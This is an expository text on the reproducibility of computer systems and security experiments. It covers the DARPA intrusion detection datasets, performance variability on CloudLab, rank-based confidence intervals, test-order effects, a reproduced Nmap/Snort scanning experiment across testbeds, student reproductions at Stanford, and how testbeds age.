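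More than 160 sites had downloaded the recordings by the time of Haines, Rossey and Lippmann's *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*. Years later, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues wrote in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (2009) that researchers still used them widely despite their known distortions. Using their own tool, they easily detected the lack of damaged packets and the uniform computers, and also found that the traffic varied extremely over time.

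There were good reasons to keep using the data. McHugh himself called the evaluations the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison, and several researchers credited them with much of their progress. The finding that detectors miss new attacks also holds despite his criticism, because it hardly depends on the background traffic, though he thought the evaluators could have reached it with far less work. But the recordings are weak evidence for comparing false alarm rates or for claiming that an anomaly detector is ready for a real network.

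The evaluators acknowledged many of these limits. Haines and colleagues warned readers to consider the simple network, light traffic and few target machines when interpreting the 1999 results. In 2003 a bulletin from NIST, the US standards institute, summarised a report that Lippmann and Haines had helped to write. The bulletin described the accuracy of intrusion detectors as still largely untested because there was no rigorous method for testing it.

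By then Lincoln Laboratory had built LARIAT, a set of tools that let other laboratories run such tests themselves. Experimenters choose how many sessions of each kind, such as file transfers or web visits, should start in each 15-minute period of the day. LARIAT then writes a script for each simulated user, with pauses between commands and small random delays between keystrokes. Before each run it clears unfinished sessions and returns the machines to a common starting state. Afterwards it checks whether each attack worked and undoes the changes.

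With LARIAT, a researcher can test a detector against several kinds of traffic, which makes it harder for the detector to do well by learning the traffic patterns of one fictional base. Attacks can also use the same internet addresses as the background traffic, so a detector can no longer identify them by address. But the attacks still come from a separate computer, and a detector might distinguish that computer's packets from the rest.

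## Why identical machines give different results

Perez-Garcia and colleagues found that results on their testbed varied more when Emulab could pick different machines for each build, though only two models of machine were available. The Utah group has since studied the same problem on CloudLab with millions of measurements. CloudLab's users don't share machines, so nobody else's programs can slow a test down.

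### Memory, disks and networks

For *Taming Performance Variability* (2018), Maricq, Duplyakin and colleagues collected 892,964 measurements from 835 servers over ten months. Every six to eight hours, a script selected a few idle servers, giving priority to any it had never tested, and measured the speed of their memory, disks and network. The researchers kept the operating system and main tools at the same versions throughout so that any differences would come from the hardware.

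To compare such different quantities, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. They calculated it for 70 combinations of test and server type.

| Measurement | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Network bandwidth | under 0.1% |
| Most memory and disk tests | 0.3% to 9% |
| Memory on one type of Dell server | 14.5% to 16% |
| Network delay | 16.9% to 29.2% |

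Network delay varied widely relative to its average, but the absolute differences were small. In the most variable case, the average was 26.3 microseconds and the standard deviation 7.7, which matters only to experiments on that timescale. Maricq and colleagues found no clear cause for the variation in the Dell servers' memory performance.

The table also leaves out the least typical servers. The researchers compared each server with all the others of its type, removed the one that differed most, and repeated the process until further removals made little difference. They removed between two and seven servers of each type, about 2 percent of the total. An ordinary user could still have been assigned one of these servers.

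One large difference in memory speed came from how the memory modules were installed. At CloudLab's Wisconsin site, an older type of server moved data through memory at about 36 gigabytes per second, but a newer type reached only 12. The newer servers had extra memory modules spread unevenly over the channels between memory and processor, and the test's data ended up mostly on one channel. After staff removed the extra modules from one server, its speed rose to the expected level. Intel permits the uneven arrangement, and the FreeBSD operating system reached full speed with this arrangement because it allocates memory differently from Linux. A comparison of the two operating systems on these servers would therefore have partly measured the effect of module placement.

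Earlier use of a machine can also affect later results. One solid-state disk sped up and slowed down in a regular pattern over several months, although the script ran a command to clear its old data before each test. The disk seems to have delayed some of the clearing, so one experiment's writes affected the next, even weeks and several reboots later.

### Processors

In 2019 Duplyakin, Uta and colleagues extended the group's tests to processors. *On Studying CPU Performance of CloudLab Hardware* reports over 1.3 million measurements from timing nine small scientific programs on nearly 1,800 servers. The Dell type with the unsteady memory again varied the most, with coefficients of variation of up to 150 percent. The next two types reached nearly 60 and 30 percent. On the Dell servers, run times varied much more for programs with 28 threads (parts that work at the same time) than for programs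 with one.

Many of the servers have two identical processors, which the researchers also compared. In most of the 270 combinations they checked, the two performed almost equally, but seven stood out. In one sorting test, only the first processor ever finished in under four seconds, a gap of up to 15 percent. In another test, the slowest runs on the Dell servers took almost five times as long as the fast ones. These slow runs came from many servers, so a single faulty machine can't be the cause.

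The study did not look for causes, but it gives experimenters a reason to tie a program to one processor, since the operating system may otherwise choose a different one each time.

### Shifts over time

By February 2020 the collection had grown to nearly 6.9 million results from over 1,600 machines, covering two years and nine months. *In Datacenter Performance, The Only Constant Is Change* (Duplyakin, Uta and colleagues, 2020) searched it for "changepoints", dates on which the usual level of a measurement moved and stayed there. The method divides a series of results into steady stretches and ignores isolated odd values.

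The number of changepoints depends on how sensitive the method is. The researchers found 583 at the lowest setting they tried and 2,439 at the highest. At their preferred setting they found 1,632, with an average of 0.4 per series of measurements for processors, 1.2 for memory and 0.9 for disks. Most shifts were smaller than 7.5 percent for processors, 20 percent for memory and 30 percent for disks.

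They traced three groups of shifts to changes that CloudLab's staff had made:

| Date | Change | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | New default version of Ubuntu Linux | Memory 2.7% slower on the Dell type, 0.8% slower on one HPE type |
| July 2019 | Small update to the Linux kernel | Programs took 1.4% longer and memory was 1.7% slower on the Dell type |
| November 2019 | New BIOS settings on another HPE type | Programs took 3.1% less time and memory was 6.0% faster |

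The slowdowns came largely from protections against security flaws. The kernel update came with a new compiler, so the researchers tested the new compiler with the old kernel and confirmed that the kernel was the cause. A user who keeps an old disk image can avoid both software changes, but not the BIOS change.

The paper's title overstates its results. Many series had no changepoint in about 500 days. At the preferred setting, one server type had none in its processor tests and another had none in its memory tests. Maricq and colleagues also found nearly all of their 70 combinations stable over time, although the 2020 paper describes their result as the opposite. They kept the software fixed and ended their data the day before CloudLab released disk images with new security protections, so they would have missed this kind of shift.

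### A confidence interval from ranks

Researchers usually report an average and a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value in 95 percent of experiments. The textbook formula assumes that results follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Maricq and colleagues tested 713 sets of measurements, each pooled from many servers, and rejected that assumption for 710 of them.

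The results have a long tail of slow runs because hardware has a maximum speed, which most runs come close to but some fall far short of. Some solid-state disks had two common speeds, and the average could fall between them, at a speed the disk hardly ever reached. With many runs, the usual formula works reasonably well even for lopsided data, but a few very slow runs can still pull the average down.

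Results from a single server were often closer to a bell curve. About 27,000 of the 43,000 sets of memory measurements tested for normality passed. Many of these sets were small, however, and a small set can pass because it has too little data to show a departure from the curve.

Maricq and colleagues recommend the median, the middle value, with an interval that depends only on the order of the results. For 100 runs it works like this:

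1. Sort the results from lowest to highest.
2. By definition, each run has a 50 percent chance of falling below the true median, whatever the shape of the distribution.
3. The number of runs below the true median therefore behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. The textbook extract *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles* bases its method on the same fact.
4. For n tosses, the average number of heads is n/2 and the standard deviation is √n/2. Here these are 50 and 5.
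5. In about 95 percent of cases, the number lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, which here means between 40.2 and 59.8.
6. The lower end of the interval is the result at position (n − 1.96√n)/2, rounded down. The upper end is at position 1 + (n + 1.96√n)/2, rounded up. For 100 runs, these are the 40th and 61st results.

If the slowest run had taken ten times longer, the interval would be the same. With 400 runs, it extends from the 180th result to the 221st, so it covers about the middle tenth of the results instead of the middle fifth. With ten runs, it extends from the lowest result to the highest, which is too wide to locate the median with much precision.

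Maricq and colleagues recommend claiming that one system is faster than another only when their confidence intervals don't overlap. The method assumes that the runs don't influence each other and that the machine's usual speed stays the same throughout. The solid-state disk violated the first assumption, and the BIOS change violated the second.

### How many runs are enough

If results follow a bell curve, a formula gives the number of runs needed for an interval of a chosen width. No such formula exists for the rank method, so Maricq and colleagues built CONFIRM, a web tool that estimates the number from CloudLab's past measurements:

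1. The user chooses a type of server and the test closest to the planned experiment, such as random reads from disk.
2. CONFIRM draws ten past results at random and calculates the rank interval.
3. It repeats the draw 200 times and averages the lower ends and the upper ends.
4. If both averages are within 1 percent of the median, it recommends ten runs. Otherwise it tries larger draws until they are.

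For random reads with many requests waiting at once, CONFIRM recommended 12 runs on one type of disk, where the coefficient of variation was 1.0 percent, and 121 on another, where it was 5.0 percent. When the second type handled one request at a time, the coefficient was 8.1 percent and CONFIRM recommended 670 runs. A modest increase in spread can therefore require many more runs.

A single atypical server also increases the number of runs needed. For nine ordinary servers, Maricq and colleagues found that CONFIRM recommended between 10 and 33 runs, depending on which of four memory tests they used. Adding one of the atypical servers raised the range to between 54 and 68.

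CONFIRM provides only a starting estimate, because a complete program may vary more or less than the disk or memory it relies on. Maricq and colleagues tell users to calculate the actual interval once they have their results. The past measurements also come from many servers. Someone who does all 121 runs on one machine will learn its median precisely, but that machine may not be typical of the others.

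### The order of the tests

While looking for the cause of the slow memory at Wisconsin, the Utah group found that if they ran a large processor test first, the memory test became three times faster and stayed fast until the next reboot. In *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement*, Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) used nearly 2.3 million trials on over 1,700 servers to investigate how common such effects are.

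Each session began with a freshly loaded operating system. The software then randomly selected either a fixed or a shuffled test order. For each of 1,880 combinations of test and server type, the researchers compared the rank intervals from fixed-order and shuffled sessions. In 72 percent of the combinations the intervals didn't overlap, so the order had changed the median. The share was 81 percent for memory tests and 56 percent for processor tests. The average difference was 8 percent for memory and 7.3 percent for processors, and the largest was over 50 percent.

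Duplyakin and colleagues say that order could change an experiment's conclusion in these cases. That count is generous because a shift in the median reverses a comparison only if it exceeds the gap between the systems compared. In one of their case studies, three scientific programs each differed by at most 0.6 percent between the two orders.

Extra repetitions don't remove bias caused by the order in which tests run. If system A always runs before system B, every repetition contains the same bias, and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Shuffling the order spreads the effect over both systems. Duplyakin and colleagues released OrderSage, a tool that runs a user's tests in fixed and shuffled orders, reboots the machine between sessions and compares the results.

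Researchers also tried OrderSage on uFS, a published file system, using the code its developers had shared. In one test, the fixed order gave a confidence interval from 117,000 to 120,000, while the shuffled order gave one from 74,000 to 121,000. The median was about 17 percent lower in the shuffled order but still more than double the rival system's, so the published conclusion held. The evidence for an order effect here is thin, because each order had only ten sessions, and with 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one difference this convincing about 40 percent of the time.

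Few researchers check for the problem. Duplyakin and colleagues examined 56 papers published at three leading conferences in 2021 and 2022. Reviewers had used each paper's shared materials to reproduce its results. Only four papers stated the order of their tests, and none of the shared materials put the tests in random order.

### When results hardly vary

In contrast, Crussell and colleagues at Sandia reported that most measurements in their comparison of physical and virtual machines barely varied between runs with the same settings. The standard deviation was often almost zero and sometimes exactly zero. The researchers suggested that this type of work may not need many repetitions.

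Their test of one client and one server was simple, and many of their measurements were counts, which depend mainly on the software. Link speed often limited large downloads, as it did CloudLab's very steady bandwidth tests, so the two groups' results agree where they measured similar things. Even at Sandia, two or three runs could easily have missed the occasional 13-second freezes.

*ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why some measurements are much steadier than others. The researchers repeatedly tested whole computer clusters in Erlangen, Germany, including one with 992 machines of identical specifications. In a heavy calculation, speed varied by up to 5 percent across these machines over about a year, but by less than 1 percent on each of the two machines that the researchers examined closely.

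Under heavy load, a processor lowers its clock speed to stay within its power limit. Chips of the same model need slightly different amounts of power for the same work, so some slow down more than others. In a comparison of two machines, the one that drew more power was also slightly slower. Graphics processors running a memory test stayed below their power limit, and their speed varied by less than 0.05 percent.

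A few runs may be enough when a network link or the program's logic determines the result and the claim concerns only that setup. A claim about a type of machine needs runs on several machines, even if repeated runs on one machine agree closely. Tests that depend on disks, memory layout or delays of a few microseconds need many runs even on one machine.

Most users care about complete applications, which may vary less than their parts. In *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?*, Henning, Vogel and colleagues (2025) ran a stream-processing program 2,366 times on Amazon's cloud, on hardware shared with other customers. The coefficient of variation was at most 3.7 percent. The program was about 2 percent slower at noon than in the early morning, and about 2.5 percent slower on Wednesdays than on Saturdays. Each result was an average over 12 minutes, which smoothed out short disturbances.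 Fewer than 0.2 percent of runs gave results far from the average, and the slowest was 42 percent below it.

Henning and colleagues also measured how reusing the same rented machines affects accuracy. They built a new set of machines for every three runs and compared the median of those three with the average over the whole study. In 95 percent of cases, the median was between 6.4 percent below and 5.2 percent above that average. For three runs drawn at random from the whole study, and so mostly from different sets of machines, the range was 4.6 percent below to 4.5 percent above. Some of this improvement may come from spreading the runs over different days. Runs on the same machines agreed more closely with each other, but their median was less accurate. With nine runs drawn at random, the error shrank to less than 3 percent in either direction, which is small enough to detect a 10 percent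 improvement in a program but not a 1 percent one.

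## What happened when a second group repeated a security experiment

A group that repeats its own experiment hundreds of times can measure how much the results vary, but it will probably repeat its own mistakes too. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories and Texas A&M University tried a harder test, in which one group ran the other's security experiment on a different testbed. *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds* (Tarman, Rollins and colleagues, 2021) describes the results and the difficulties in getting them.

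### A scan of 24 devices

The experiment imitates the early stage of an attack on a power grid, like the one on Ukraine's grid in 2016. An intruder already controls a computer in a power company's control centre and uses it to search for vulnerable equipment in the substations, while an intrusion detector monitors the network for signs of the search. In *Cyber Threat Modeling and Validation* (2020), Vugrin, Cruz and colleagues modelled mathematically how fast the intruder progresses and how soon the search is detected. They checked the model against an experiment on an emulated network at Sandia, which researchers at Texas A&M later set out to reproduce.

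The network had eight substations with three devices each. The intruder used Nmap, a widely used scanning program, to try to connect to one port (a numbered entry point for a service) on every device. Four of the 24 devices had open ports and accepted the connection, which marked them as vulnerable. Eight had closed ports and rejected it. The other twelve filtered out the request and never answered. The open-source detector, Snort, raised an alert if it counted more than five rejected connections within 60 seconds.

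Nmap can scan slowly to avoid notice. The slow attack scanned four devices at a time with a 10-second delay, and the fast attack scanned six at a time with a 5-second delay. The researchers ran each attack under controlled conditions, with the devices in a fixed order and no packet loss, and under random conditions, with a new order each time and every machine dropping 10 percent of the packets it received. Each group ran each scenario 100 times and recorded how many devices of each kind Nmap had found by each second and when Snort raised its alert.

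Sandia used minimega, which gave each device its own virtual machine. Texas A&M used CORE, an emulator that gives each device a container. Like Emulab's virtual nodes, the containers share one operating system and compete for its resources. Both groups used the same versions of Nmap and Snort.

### What the second group still had to ask

Texas A&M had the published paper and Sandia's own files, including the network layout, the scripts that ran the experiment and the Snort settings. Some details were still missing, so the groups had to agree on which devices would have open, closed or filtered ports, and on the order in which Nmap would scan them. The original study had used only random orders, so it had no fixed order to report. The order greatly affects the result because the slow attack can find all four open devices in its first group if they come first, but finds none until the end if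 they come last.

The paper also said that the machines used Linux's firewall to drop packets, but it did not give the exact rules. The groups settled on one rule that blocked the tested port on the filtered devices and another that dropped a tenth of all incoming packets.

Even then, the results from the two sites differed considerably. The groups exchanged their alert logs and packet recordings and found that one had restarted Snort for every run, while the other had left it running, so Snort's 60-second count could include rejected connections from the previous run. If four of these were still in the count when a new run began, Snort would need only two more rejections to raise an alert, instead of six, and the attacker would seem easier to catch. Once both groups restarted Snort for each run, their results matched much more closely.

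The developers who tested Utah's workbench had asked whether each run inherits state from the last one. In this experiment it did, and the inherited state changed a security result. Tarman and colleagues don't say which group had left Snort running. That group would have had trouble finding the error alone, because 99 of its 100 runs followed another run and could have been distorted in the same way. A complete copy of its disk images would not have revealed the error either, because the leftover count was in the memory of a running program.

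The Snort error was large enough to notice. In slides about the study, Tarman, Swiler and colleagues (2021) warned that it can be hard to tell whether a small difference comes from the platform or from a setup mistake. They considered expert knowledge critical for telling the two apart, and statistical tests helpful.

### Comparing two sets of runs

Under controlled conditions, the number of devices Nmap had found was the same at Sandia and Texas A&M at every second of both the slow and the fast attack. Whether the experiment ran on containers or virtual machines made no difference to the scan at one-second resolution.

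Under random conditions, the average curves were similar but not identical, and the fast attack gave more consistent results than the slow one. Neither testbed let the researchers set the random number generator's seed, so they could not give both sites the same sequence of orders and losses and had to judge whether two sets of 100 different runs were alike.

For this they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and not only averages. At a given second, it works like this:

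1. For each possible number of devices, calculate the share of a site's runs that had found that many or fewer. Together, these shares form the site's cumulative distribution.
2. Find the gap between the two sites' shares at each number.
3. Take the largest gap and call it D.
4. Calculate the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if both sites' runs came from the same distribution. This is the p-value. If it is below 0.05, the test rejects the assumption that the distributions are the same.

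Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues (2023), in *Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed*, a follow-up by the same two groups, give a made-up example with 1,000 runs at each site. Twenty seconds into the scan, 200 runs at Texas A&M have found no open devices and 600 have found one. At Sandia the numbers are 250 and 630. If all the remaining runs have found two, the shares are as follows:

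| Open devices found | Texas A&M | Sandia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| One or none | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Two or fewer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Here D is 0.08. With n runs at each site, the test rejects when D is greater than √(−ln(0.025)/n), or about 1.92/√n. With 1,000 runs at each site, this limit is 0.061, so the test rejects. With 100 runs, the limit is 0.192, so the test does not reject, even though the shares are the same.

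The area metric adds up the gaps instead of taking the largest. Its result is in the same units as the measurement, so in this example the sites differ by 0.13 devices. That is also the difference between their averages, 1.00 and 0.87, because Sandia's share is never below Texas A&M's. The metric has no standard limit, so somebody has to decide how large an area is acceptable.

Tarman and colleagues also tried the t-test, which compares averages, and the relative Hausdorff distance, a measure from the study of large graphs. They found that the t-test was too erratic for such small whole numbers and that the Hausdorff distance tended to jump between a few values. They recommend using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test together with the area metric, because the test often stayed at a p-value of 1 while the area metric detected small differences.

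The random scenarios passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but this is only modest evidence that the sites' results agree. With 100 runs per site, the scenarios would have passed even if the cumulative shares had differed by as much as 19 percentage points.

### Milliseconds rejected, tens of seconds accepted

The test results for the alert times were stranger. In the fast attack under controlled conditions, the two sites' times differed by only milliseconds, yet the p-value was 0 to three decimal places. In the slow attack under random conditions, the times differed by tens of seconds, but the sites passed the test with a p-value of 0.155.

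Like the rank-based intervals that the Utah group uses for medians, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test depends only on the order of the results. If all the alerts at one site come between 10.000 and 10.001 seconds after the start, and all those at the other come between 10.002 and 10.003, then at 10.001 seconds the first site has raised all its alerts and the second none. D is therefore 1, the largest possible value, and it would still be 1 if the times were in hours. In the slow attack, the random order and the lost packets scattered each site's alerts so widely that the two sets mostly overlapped, and D was small.

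The difference between the sites was not very small, however. With 100 runs at each site, a p-value of 0.155 corresponds to a D of about 0.16, which means that at some point in the attack, the share of alerts already raised was about 16 percentage points higher at one site than at the other. The test shows only that chance could easily have produced this difference.

Tarman and colleagues conclude that the right comparison depends on the question, and that researchers should set limits on absolute differences as well as test the distributions. Such a limit is the tolerance ε from Ricci and colleagues' definition of a repeatable experiment, applied to two laboratories. A second group can call a result reproduced if the difference between the sites, including the uncertainty from a limited number of runs, is too small to change the answer to the experiment's question. The group has to choose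 the limit before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick one that gives the verdict it wants.

By this standard, the same data can support different verdicts. For a power company that wants to know whether the alert comes early enough for an operator to respond, the fast-attack result was reproduced, since nobody can respond within milliseconds. A researcher comparing Snort's reaction time in containers and virtual machines should conclude that it differs between them, or that something else in the two setups affects the timing. For the slow attack, a company might ask how likely Snort is to detect the intruder within a minute. If a difference of 10 percentage points would affect its decision, 100 runs per site are too few to tell whether the result was reproduced.

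### Adding real devices

Both testbeds in the first study were emulated, so they could have agreed with each other and still been unrealistic. In the follow-up, Texas A&M therefore used real industrial equipment for the four open devices: an automation controller and three protective relays, which guard a power system against physical faults. The other 20 devices were still containers, because the laboratory had only a few physical ones. A real network switch connected all the devices, and Nmap and Snort ran on separate laptops. The groups compared 1,000 runs of each scenario with 1,000 from Sandia's virtual machines.

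At first the real devices refused the scan because they accepted connections only from the controller in the control centre, which a real intruder would have had to impersonate. The researchers instead added the scanning laptop to the list of approved computers, partly to keep the attack traffic easy to recognise. This let them compare the scans, but it required turning off a protection that the emulated devices never had. Any agreement between the two networks is therefore evidence about how a scan proceeds once the devices answer, but gives a power company little evidence about how easily an intruder could reach them.

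The physical setup also introduced new sources of error. The switch sent Snort a copy of each packet as it entered and another as it left, which doubled the number of alerts until the researchers changed which ports it copied. The two laptops could not communicate through the switch's filters, so each followed a timetable. If their clocks had drifted apart, the Snort laptop could have recorded traffic from one run as part of another, so the researchers set both clocks from an internet time server before each series of runs and then disconnected the laptops.

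The second group could not reproduce the packet loss exactly. At Sandia, every machine dropped packets, so both Nmap's request and the device's reply could be lost. The second group could not make the relays and controllers drop packets, so only the scanning laptop did, and only replies could be lost.

The results still agreed. Under controlled conditions, the counts were identical at every second. Under random conditions, no p-value for the number of devices found fell below 0.05. With 1,000 runs per site, the cumulative shares therefore never differed by more than about 6 percentage points. This was a much stricter test than in the first study. The agreement near the end of each scan is weaker evidence, because by then Nmap had found all four open devices in nearly every run at both sites.

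Huang and colleagues noticed that the p-values for open devices varied widely. Nmap could find only between zero and four of these devices, so a small change in the runs could noticeably shift the distribution. To measure this effect, they used the bootstrap, which imitates repeating an experiment by drawing new samples from the existing results. They drew 1,000 runs from each site's results, allowing the same run to appear more than once, recalculated the p-values, and repeated the process 500 times. For much of the fast attack, at least 5 percent of these samples failed the test, while another 5 percent had a p-value of 1. A single p-value is therefore an unreliable basis for saying that two testbeds agree, and the small size of the gaps between their results is better evidence.

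Huang and colleagues regard the emulation as validated, which is fair for the progress of this scan on a network of this size. Validating it took substantial work by experts, even though the two groups had already reproduced the experiment once.

Sandia has also looked for ways to detect when the platform affects an experiment. Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues (2022) ran many emulations in parallel, enough to overload the hardware at some point, and used statistical tests to compare telemetry from the runs. This could help a second group tell whether a problem came from an overloaded computer or a wrong setting.

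### Testing other people's defences

Reproduction can also mean testing whether a new system works for people other than its inventors. *Replicated testbed experiments for the evaluation of a wide-range of ddos defenses* (Hussain, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2020) evaluates six defences against distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a target with traffic. The defences came from separate developers in a DARPA programme, and Hussain and colleagues tested them over a year on DETERLab and Amazon's commercial cloud. They point out that new defences are usually tested inside company networks, where outside researchers and students have little or no access.

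Unlike the Sandia researchers, these evaluators were assessing new technologies, so they had no earlier set of runs to match with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. To compare defences fairly, they needed similar attacks and measures for all of them. *Benchmarks for DDoS Defense Evaluation*, by Mirkovic, Arikan and colleagues, had earlier proposed a common method consisting of standard attack scenarios, instructions for running the tests, and measures of a defence's effectiveness, cost and security. Without such a standard, a defence may look better than its rivals only because its developers tested it against an easier attack.

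Testing a defence on two platforms helps show whether it depends on one of them. But a cloud and a security testbed differ in many ways, so if a defence does worse on one, the evaluators still have to find the cause, as the Sandia and Texas A&M groups did with their packet recordings.

### Students who rebuilt published experiments

The Stanford networking course has produced far more reproductions than either of these projects. It began with Mininet-HiFi, Stanford's single-server emulator, which is designed to detect when it has failed to keep accurate time, so that an overloaded server doesn't distort the results unnoticed. When its developers presented it at a conference, Mininet (2012) advertised their paper as "runnable", meaning that readers should be able to repeat every result with a click, using the authors' own setup.

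*Reproducible Network Experiments Using Container-Based Emulation* reports that 37 students in the first class used the emulator to replicate 16 published results of their own choosing. In the course's first five years, according to Yan and McKeown, students worked in pairs on three-week projects. Each pair picked a figure or table important to a paper's argument, contacted the paper's authors and tried to recreate the experiment, usually in an emulator on Amazon's cloud. They published their code, data and findings on a blog, and another pair had to be able to rerun everything in two steps, installing the code and starting it.

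The course produced over a hundred projects in those five years. Most succeeded, and a few failed each year. Yan and McKeown judged success by whether the students had recreated the experiment, whether their results had a similar shape to the originals, and whether they could explain any differences. This is a much looser standard than the statistical tests at Sandia. One pair recreated an attack in which a receiver acknowledges data before it arrives, which tricks senders into flooding the network. The original experiment was a simulation, and the students' emulated version gave a more jagged curve and could not handle more than 64 victims. The project counted as a success because the overall pattern matched and the students explained the differences.

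Reproducing the general shape of the original results is a reasonable standard when the emulator cannot match the original hardware. Some of the original experiments used hundreds of machines with links of 10 to 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), while a typical emulator could handle tens or hundreds of machines and links of 1 to 10 Gb/s. Students had to scale such experiments down, so absolute speeds could not match. A scaled-down result with a similar shape can confirm that one method beats another, but not that the advantage is the same size at full scale.

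The failures had several causes:

- Some emulators lacked a feature that the experiment needed, or did not work well with other software. One pair had trouble combining Mininet with the program that controlled its switches.
- Some students were too ambitious. One pair found the original video and network recordings for a study of video streaming but ran out of time looking for software that could solve its optimisation problem.
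- Other software had changed since the paper appeared. One group could not confirm that a method of managing queues in routers, called RED, gave much better speeds than simply dropping packets when a short queue was full. The likeliest reason was that TCP had improved in the meantime.

Missing materials made the work harder. Of the 40 papers studied, only nine came with code to generate the traffic or other workload for the system. Another 17 described the workload in enough detail for students to recreate it, and students had to devise their own for the remaining 14. Yan and McKeown found that the availability of code strongly affected whether a project succeeded. But students who had to design their own experiments came to understand the systems well and often succeeded too.

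The projects show that two students can often recreate an important result within weeks when they have help from teaching staff and, in many cases, the original authors. A stranger with only the paper would lack that help. The high success rate also doesn't measure how reliable networking research is, because students picked papers that interested them and seemed feasible, and the most popular ones were probably easy to set up in the recommended emulators.

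By the time of P-RECS's *3rd International Workshop on Practical Reproducible Evaluation of Systems* (2020), over 500 students had taken part in the course and the number of papers had passed 50. In 2025, Stanford replaced the three-week project with a quarter-long one for groups of three or four (Stanford, 2025). Their reports had to show the new results next to the original ones and say where the methods differed. Stanford also asked the groups to discuss why any results disagreed.

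Students sometimes found what looked like an error in the original study. One group compared Hedera, a system for directing traffic in data centres, with ECMP, a standard method that spreads traffic over several equally good paths. Their Hedera results matched the published ones exactly, both on real hardware and in the Mininet emulator, but on hardware ECMP consistently did much better than the paper had reported. When they switched on spanning tree, a feature that disables spare links to prevent loops and that nobody would expect in a data centre, ECMP's performance fell to exactly the published level. The original researchers had probably left the feature on by accident, which would have made Hedera's advantage look larger than it was. The students asked them to check, but the original testbed had been gone for years.

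## What happens to experiments as software and testbeds age

An experiment can become unrepeatable even if nobody changes it, because the software, machines and testbeds it depends on keep changing. Two of the Stanford projects had this problem. One needed a testbed that no longer existed, and the other probably failed because TCP had improved.

### Old disk images

Saving a copy of the whole disk protects an experiment from software updates. Ricci and colleagues favoured this approach because researchers usually write software to test one hypothesis and then move on. They wanted testbeds to recreate the original conditions so that neither authors nor later users would have to adapt the software to each new operating system. In 2015 they noted that Emulab still booted Red Hat Linux 7 on the 600 MHz PCs it had opened with fifteen years earlier.

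An exact copy also preserves every security hole discovered since it was made. Patches close the holes but can change the results, as happened when updates slowed some CloudLab servers. In a security experiment, a patch may remove the thing under study, as DETERLab's operators found when the Scalper worm no longer spread on newer software.

Apt's staff normally leave old standard disk images alone and add new versions, but they sometimes patch an old one to fix a critical flaw. A researcher who needs the unpatched image has to request that exact version. To save space, Apt stores one full image and, for later versions, only the blocks that changed.

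Isolation makes an unpatched machine less dangerous, but it can stop the experiment from working. According to the SPHERE team's article for USENIX, most experiments on the new testbed can reach the internet, because users need to install software and download code. The riskiest experiments run in full containment. That suits an old, vulnerable disk, but any setup script that downloads a package will fail. With internet access, the script may install a newer version than the original experiment used. A researcher can avoid both problems by putting everything the experiment needs on the disk before saving it.

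Old disk images also fail on new machines, because an operating system usually has no drivers for network cards and disk controllers released after it. Emulab avoided this for a time by keeping its old PCs, but an Emulab notice (2025) about a planned power cut lists four types of experiment machine, and the original PCs are not among them.

Newer machines wear out too. In *Emulab d820 availability*, Vipat (2026) asked why one of those four types had become unavailable. The testbed had been automatically withdrawing these machines after failures, and staff soon returned them to service. A virtual machine that imitates old hardware can keep an old disk usable for longer, but it may change results that depend on timing, as the Sandia comparison of network cards showed.

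### Code that no longer builds

Many authors share only their code and leave readers to recreate the rest. *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and colleagues, 2013), the best-known survey of how often this works, succeeded with about one paper in five. The survey, which Ricci and colleagues cited, tested only whether the code would build. The University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science* page calls this "weak repeatability", since a program can build and still give different results.

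The share of papers whose code could be built depended heavily on how hard people tried. A revised version of *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and Warren, 2015) reports that, among the papers whose results relied on code, the researchers obtained and built the code within 30 minutes for 32.3 percent. The share rose to 48.3 percent with extra effort, and to 54.0 percent when they also counted code that its authors said would build with reasonable effort.

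Others disputed many of the failures. Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"* lists 34 papers whose code built although the survey had marked it as failing, and it lists only two confirmed failures. Another 14 disputed cases still needed checking, and the project had no verdict on 63 more. The 36 checked papers were probably not typical, because people had most reason to check a verdict they thought was wrong. Even so, many of the original failures were evidently avoidable. They still matter to a researcher who wants to compare a new system with five older ones and cannot spend days on each.

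### When a testbed closes

Senel (2021) describes a weakness shared by PlanetLab, Emulab, GENI and many other testbeds. Each relied on a small group to maintain control software written specially for testbeds, adapt it to new hardware, and supply tools and training materials. When the NYU Secure Systems Lab retired its Seattle testbed, Sensibility, a smartphone testbed that used much of Seattle's code, ended as well (NYU Secure Systems Lab, 2018).

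PlanetLab's American operation closed in 2020, after its last major group of users moved to new infrastructure. The European branch kept changing its underlying software. PlanetLab Europe's *A special welcome to PlanetLab Users From the US* announced a move to its third system, EdgeNet, which runs programs in the kind of containers companies use. In April 2026, after the move to PlanetLab V3, PlanetLab Europe turned its old website into an archive that supports no new accounts or experiments.

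New software can also be hard to set up on an ageing testbed. Vermeulen, Ljuma and colleagues set up the same experiment on EdgeNet and on the American and European PlanetLab networks (*Internet measurements on EdgeNet*). Setup was easiest on EdgeNet because the experiment needed several software libraries and a recent compiler.

Moving a PlanetLab experiment's software does not restore the server locations and internet conditions it originally depended on. Anyone reviving Flexlab's live version would have to find new machines to pair with the Emulab machines. Flexlab's stored measurements are easier to reuse, if someone has kept them.

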